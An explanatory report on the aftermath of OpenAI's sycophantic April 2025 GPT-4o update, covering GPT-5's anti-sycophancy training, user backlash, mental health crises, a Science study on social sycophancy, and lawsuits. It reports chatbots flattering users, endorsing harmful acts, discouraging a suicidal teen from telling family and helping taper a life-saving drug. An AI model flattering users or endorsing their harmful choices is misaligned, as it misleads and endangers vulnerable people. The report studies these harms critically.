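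The first promise most directly addresses what went wrong in April, because it would let OpenAI stop a release when testers were uneasy about it. But OpenAI did not give the testers a veto or say who would decide when their judgement conflicted with the metrics. It also did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward signal, although it had said on 29 April that it would revise how it uses feedback. In July, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently. Georgetown Law was also still asking who had authorised the release.

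Early outside checks were limited. After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether she was a god. It replied that she might be one metaphorically, but that "no evidence supports that any human is an actual deity". This was better than the reported replies in which ChatGPT called users divine messengers, but one answer to an absurd question is weak evidence of how the model handles a bad business plan or a decision to stop medication.

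After the backlash, researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford proposed a more systematic test, a benchmark called Elephant. They found sycophancy in every large language model they tested, VentureBeat reported. Those models came from many companies, so one faulty update can't explain the result. The result also doesn't show how much the return from HH to GG helped. Measuring that would require giving both versions the same questions, and OpenAI had already withdrawn HH.

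## What later events and studies showed

Eight weeks after the flattery episode, Roose and Newton interviewed Altman and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, at the first live taping of Hard Fork, in San Francisco. The interview came out on 27 June 2025. The hosts brought up the sycophantic update and newer stories of people whom chatbots had led into conspiracy theories and mystical experiences, and asked Altman whether he wanted that to stop.

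"Of course we want it to stop," he said. He explained that when someone in a crisis talks to ChatGPT, OpenAI tries to have it suggest professional help or a talk with family. When a conversation goes down a rabbit hole, the company tries to cut it off or get the user to think differently. He said he did not want to repeat the mistake of earlier technology companies, which reacted too slowly to the psychological effects of their products.

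One host proposed bluntly warning users that they are not talking to God. Altman replied that ChatGPT already tells people things like that, and that some users complain and change their custom instructions. He said OpenAI hadn't "yet figured out how a warning gets through" to users on the edge of a psychotic break. His answer shows a weakness in Newton's advice to edit custom instructions, because users can also edit them to get more reassurance.

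The executives also argued that helpful conversations probably far outnumber harmful ones, and they mentioned people who had repaired marriages or reconciled with estranged relatives. These were anecdotes, and ChatGPT had only one person's account of each quarrel. Researchers later tested what happens when a chatbot takes the user's side in such a conflict.

### GPT-5 and the users who wanted GPT-4o back

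OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company trained the new model directly against sycophancy by scoring how sycophantic its answers were in conversations resembling real use and using that score as a reward signal. In April, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, where lower is better. GPT-5's fast model, which answers most questions, scored 0.052, and its slower reasoning model scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, OpenAI found that the fast model was sycophantic 69 percent less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75 percent less often with paying users.

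The comparison used that summer's version of GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how bad the April update was. OpenAI also judged the model with a score much like the one it had used to train it, and its A/B tests in April had the same weakness. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, warned that flattery is more dangerous when people don't notice it, though it granted that a subtler chatbot was a large improvement in the short term. It helps that the A/B figures come from real conversations, but they still depend on OpenAI's judgement of what counts as sycophantic.

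Many users hated the change. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that called it "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history". The writer said GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool for me", that it had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life, and that its warmth and understanding felt human. Other users complained that their workflows had broken overnight, and they suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper, weaker models.

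Someone can value a warm, patient chatbot and object to its removal without notice, even if they don't want to hear that every idea is brilliant. The users who missed GPT-4o also weren't asking for the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than three months earlier. Still, the version they missed scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as its replacement, so some of its warmth may have been undeserved agreement.

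Altman announced on Sunday 10 August that GPT-4o would return. At a dinner with reporters that Thursday, he admitted that OpenAI had "definitely screwed some things up". The company had assumed that almost everyone would welcome a better model. He said "a very small percentage" of users were in parasocial relationships with a chatbot, meaning one-sided emotional attachments. Newton, who was there, wrote in Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* that the launch had set off the largest user backlash in the company's history. By that account, people reacted more strongly to losing GPT-4o than to its flattery in April, though Newton gave no figures for either protest.

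*Hard Fork* covered the protest on 15 August. According to The New York Times's episode description, the hosts discussed why the criticism had surprised OpenAI and what it indicated about people's "deepening emotional relationships" with chatbots. In his column, Newton wrote that AI companies should give at least several months' notice before removing a model, unless the model risks catastrophic harm. He also wanted them to let users choose a model, or at least show them which one is answering, and to expect to change such widely used products more slowly.

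In the spring Newton had worried that companies would give people whatever they liked, and now he was asking OpenAI not to take away a model they liked suddenly. The two positions are compatible, since the model would still be retired when the notice period ended. But his exception for catastrophic harm leaves open what to do about a model that seriously harms a small share of its users. Several months' notice would keep such a model available to the people most attached to it.

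### Mental health crises and the "Code Orange" memo

In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died.

The April update can explain little of this, because it was in use for less than a week and the warning signs came before it. In March, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human and was revealing cosmic secrets to them. Adam Raine, a California teenager, also began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, under an earlier version of GPT-4o. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. He took his own life in April. The rollback returned users to GG, which was also sycophantic, and people continued to fall into crisis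 through the spring and summer.

A collection of cases also can't establish how common such crises are, or how many of these people would have become ill anyway. OpenAI tried to estimate the scale after GPT-5 came out. In a sample of conversations, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, and possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15 percent. These signs in text aren't diagnoses and don't show whether ChatGPT contributed. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because 5 to 15 percent of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

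OpenAI had also studied heavy use with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. A rise in use is therefore poor evidence that users are doing well. The finding doesn't prove that heavy use harms people, because distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often.

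Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update led to 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards for mental health conversations.

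That same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute their account of the message to four employees with access to the company's Slack.

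This is more direct evidence of pressure to increase engagement than anything Roose and Newton had in May. OpenAI set a target for daily use just when the head of ChatGPT thought a safer model was failing to win people over. But this doesn't show that anyone planned to reach the target with flattery, and the personalities ChatGPT had begun to offer by then included "candid" as well as "friendly".

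OpenAI kept GPT-4o available until 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement on 29 January and explained that it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move creative work and preferred its conversational style and warmth. Their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users pick a Friendly style and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure counts people who deliberately selected an old model, so it is weak evidence of how many would have liked its manner in a new one.

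### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

The best test so far of how sycophancy affects ordinary users is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* on 26 March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image, even if it never endorses a false claim. In one of their examples, a chatbot answers "You did what's right for you" to someone who admits doing something wrong.

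The researchers first measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and open models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. On general requests for advice, human answers endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time. The models' average was 48 higher, apparently in percentage points, since the researchers plot it as a difference from the human figure. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. When users described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed 47 percent of them.

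Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects. The researchers had registered their analyses in advance. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was with the approving version.

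| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three. But they came from a single conversation about a conflict the participant presumably already had a view on.

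Neither a warm, human-like style nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to these two ratings. The result for style supports the concern that toning down the praise, as OpenAI tried to do with its April prompt patch, can leave the more harmful agreement in place.

Participants also rated the approving AI's replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, and their stated likelihood of returning to it with similar questions was 13 percent higher. They had more trust in its competence and integrity. These are differences in average ratings, and nobody tracked whether people came back.

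The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral condition. They compared approval only with criticism, so they can't show how much of the difference came from approval hardening people's views and how much from criticism softening them. The preference for approving replies is ambiguous in the same way, since people may have disliked criticism more than they enjoyed approval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing condition and explain that participants often read supposedly neutral replies as approval. They also caution that their results may not apply in cultures with other social norms. In the live chats, unlike the Reddit cases, no community had judged who was at fault, so the approving chatbot may sometimes have been right.

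*Science* later published a critical letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. It accepts that the experiments establish a causal link and calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training on user preferences, but argues that questions about method and interpretation remain.

People revolted against the April update despite their preference for approval, most likely because they dislike flattery when they notice it, as they did with April's absurd praise. In the experiments, people read a plausible reply about their own quarrel, and they often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The same explanation fits the August protest, in which people defended a model that many of them felt had understood them.

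Neither these results nor the system card covers the chatbots people were using at the end of 2026. GPT-4o was one of the 11 models, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT on the same day.

### Verdicts against social media companies and lawsuits against OpenAI

In the week that Cheng and colleagues published, two American jury verdicts strengthened the hosts' comparison between chatbots and social media. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay the state 375 million dollars for failing to protect young people from predators on Instagram. A Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had knowingly designed platforms that addicted a young girl, causing depression and self-harm, according to Question Everything's *Meta Knew They Were Addicting Kids. Now They’re Paying for It* (2026). Roose and Newton discussed the verdicts on 3 April 2026, in The New York Times' *The Future of Addictive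 Design + Going Deep at DeepMind + HatGPT* (2026). According to its description, the episode covers what the decisions mean for AI chatbots as well as for social platforms.

The Los Angeles case is the closer parallel, because it concerned a product's design. Social media companies have long relied on Section 230, an American law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google* argues that AI companies lack the same basis for this defence, because a chatbot generates its own text. It adds that the only court to have considered whether free-speech protections cover a chatbot's output had declined to apply them. The article takes the plaintiffs' side but concedes that AI companies can still blame other causes in a person's life. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara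 University, rejects the distinction between design and content even for social media. In *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, he told Scientific American that if courts accept the distinction, plaintiffs will always sue over design and Section 230 will mean nothing.

Families had begun suing OpenAI before those verdicts. Raine's parents filed a wrongful-death suit in August 2025, and the company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. On 6 November, two legal groups filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to the Japanese incident archive Remember Who Did What. In another suit over GPT-4o, filed in July 2026, a man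 with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*).

On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, also announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note that many of the accusations resemble those the states had recently settled with Meta, and count five private complaints in the same week. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits on 16 October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

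Another case recalls the user whom ChatGPT praised for stopping medication. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. If so, ChatGPT went beyond approving of a decision and helped carry it out. The woman died in 2026, long after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update.

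All these filings are allegations. In the suits over GPT-4o, evidence about the April update can't by itself show how another version responded to a particular user months earlier or later, because OpenAI repeatedly changed the model under the same name.
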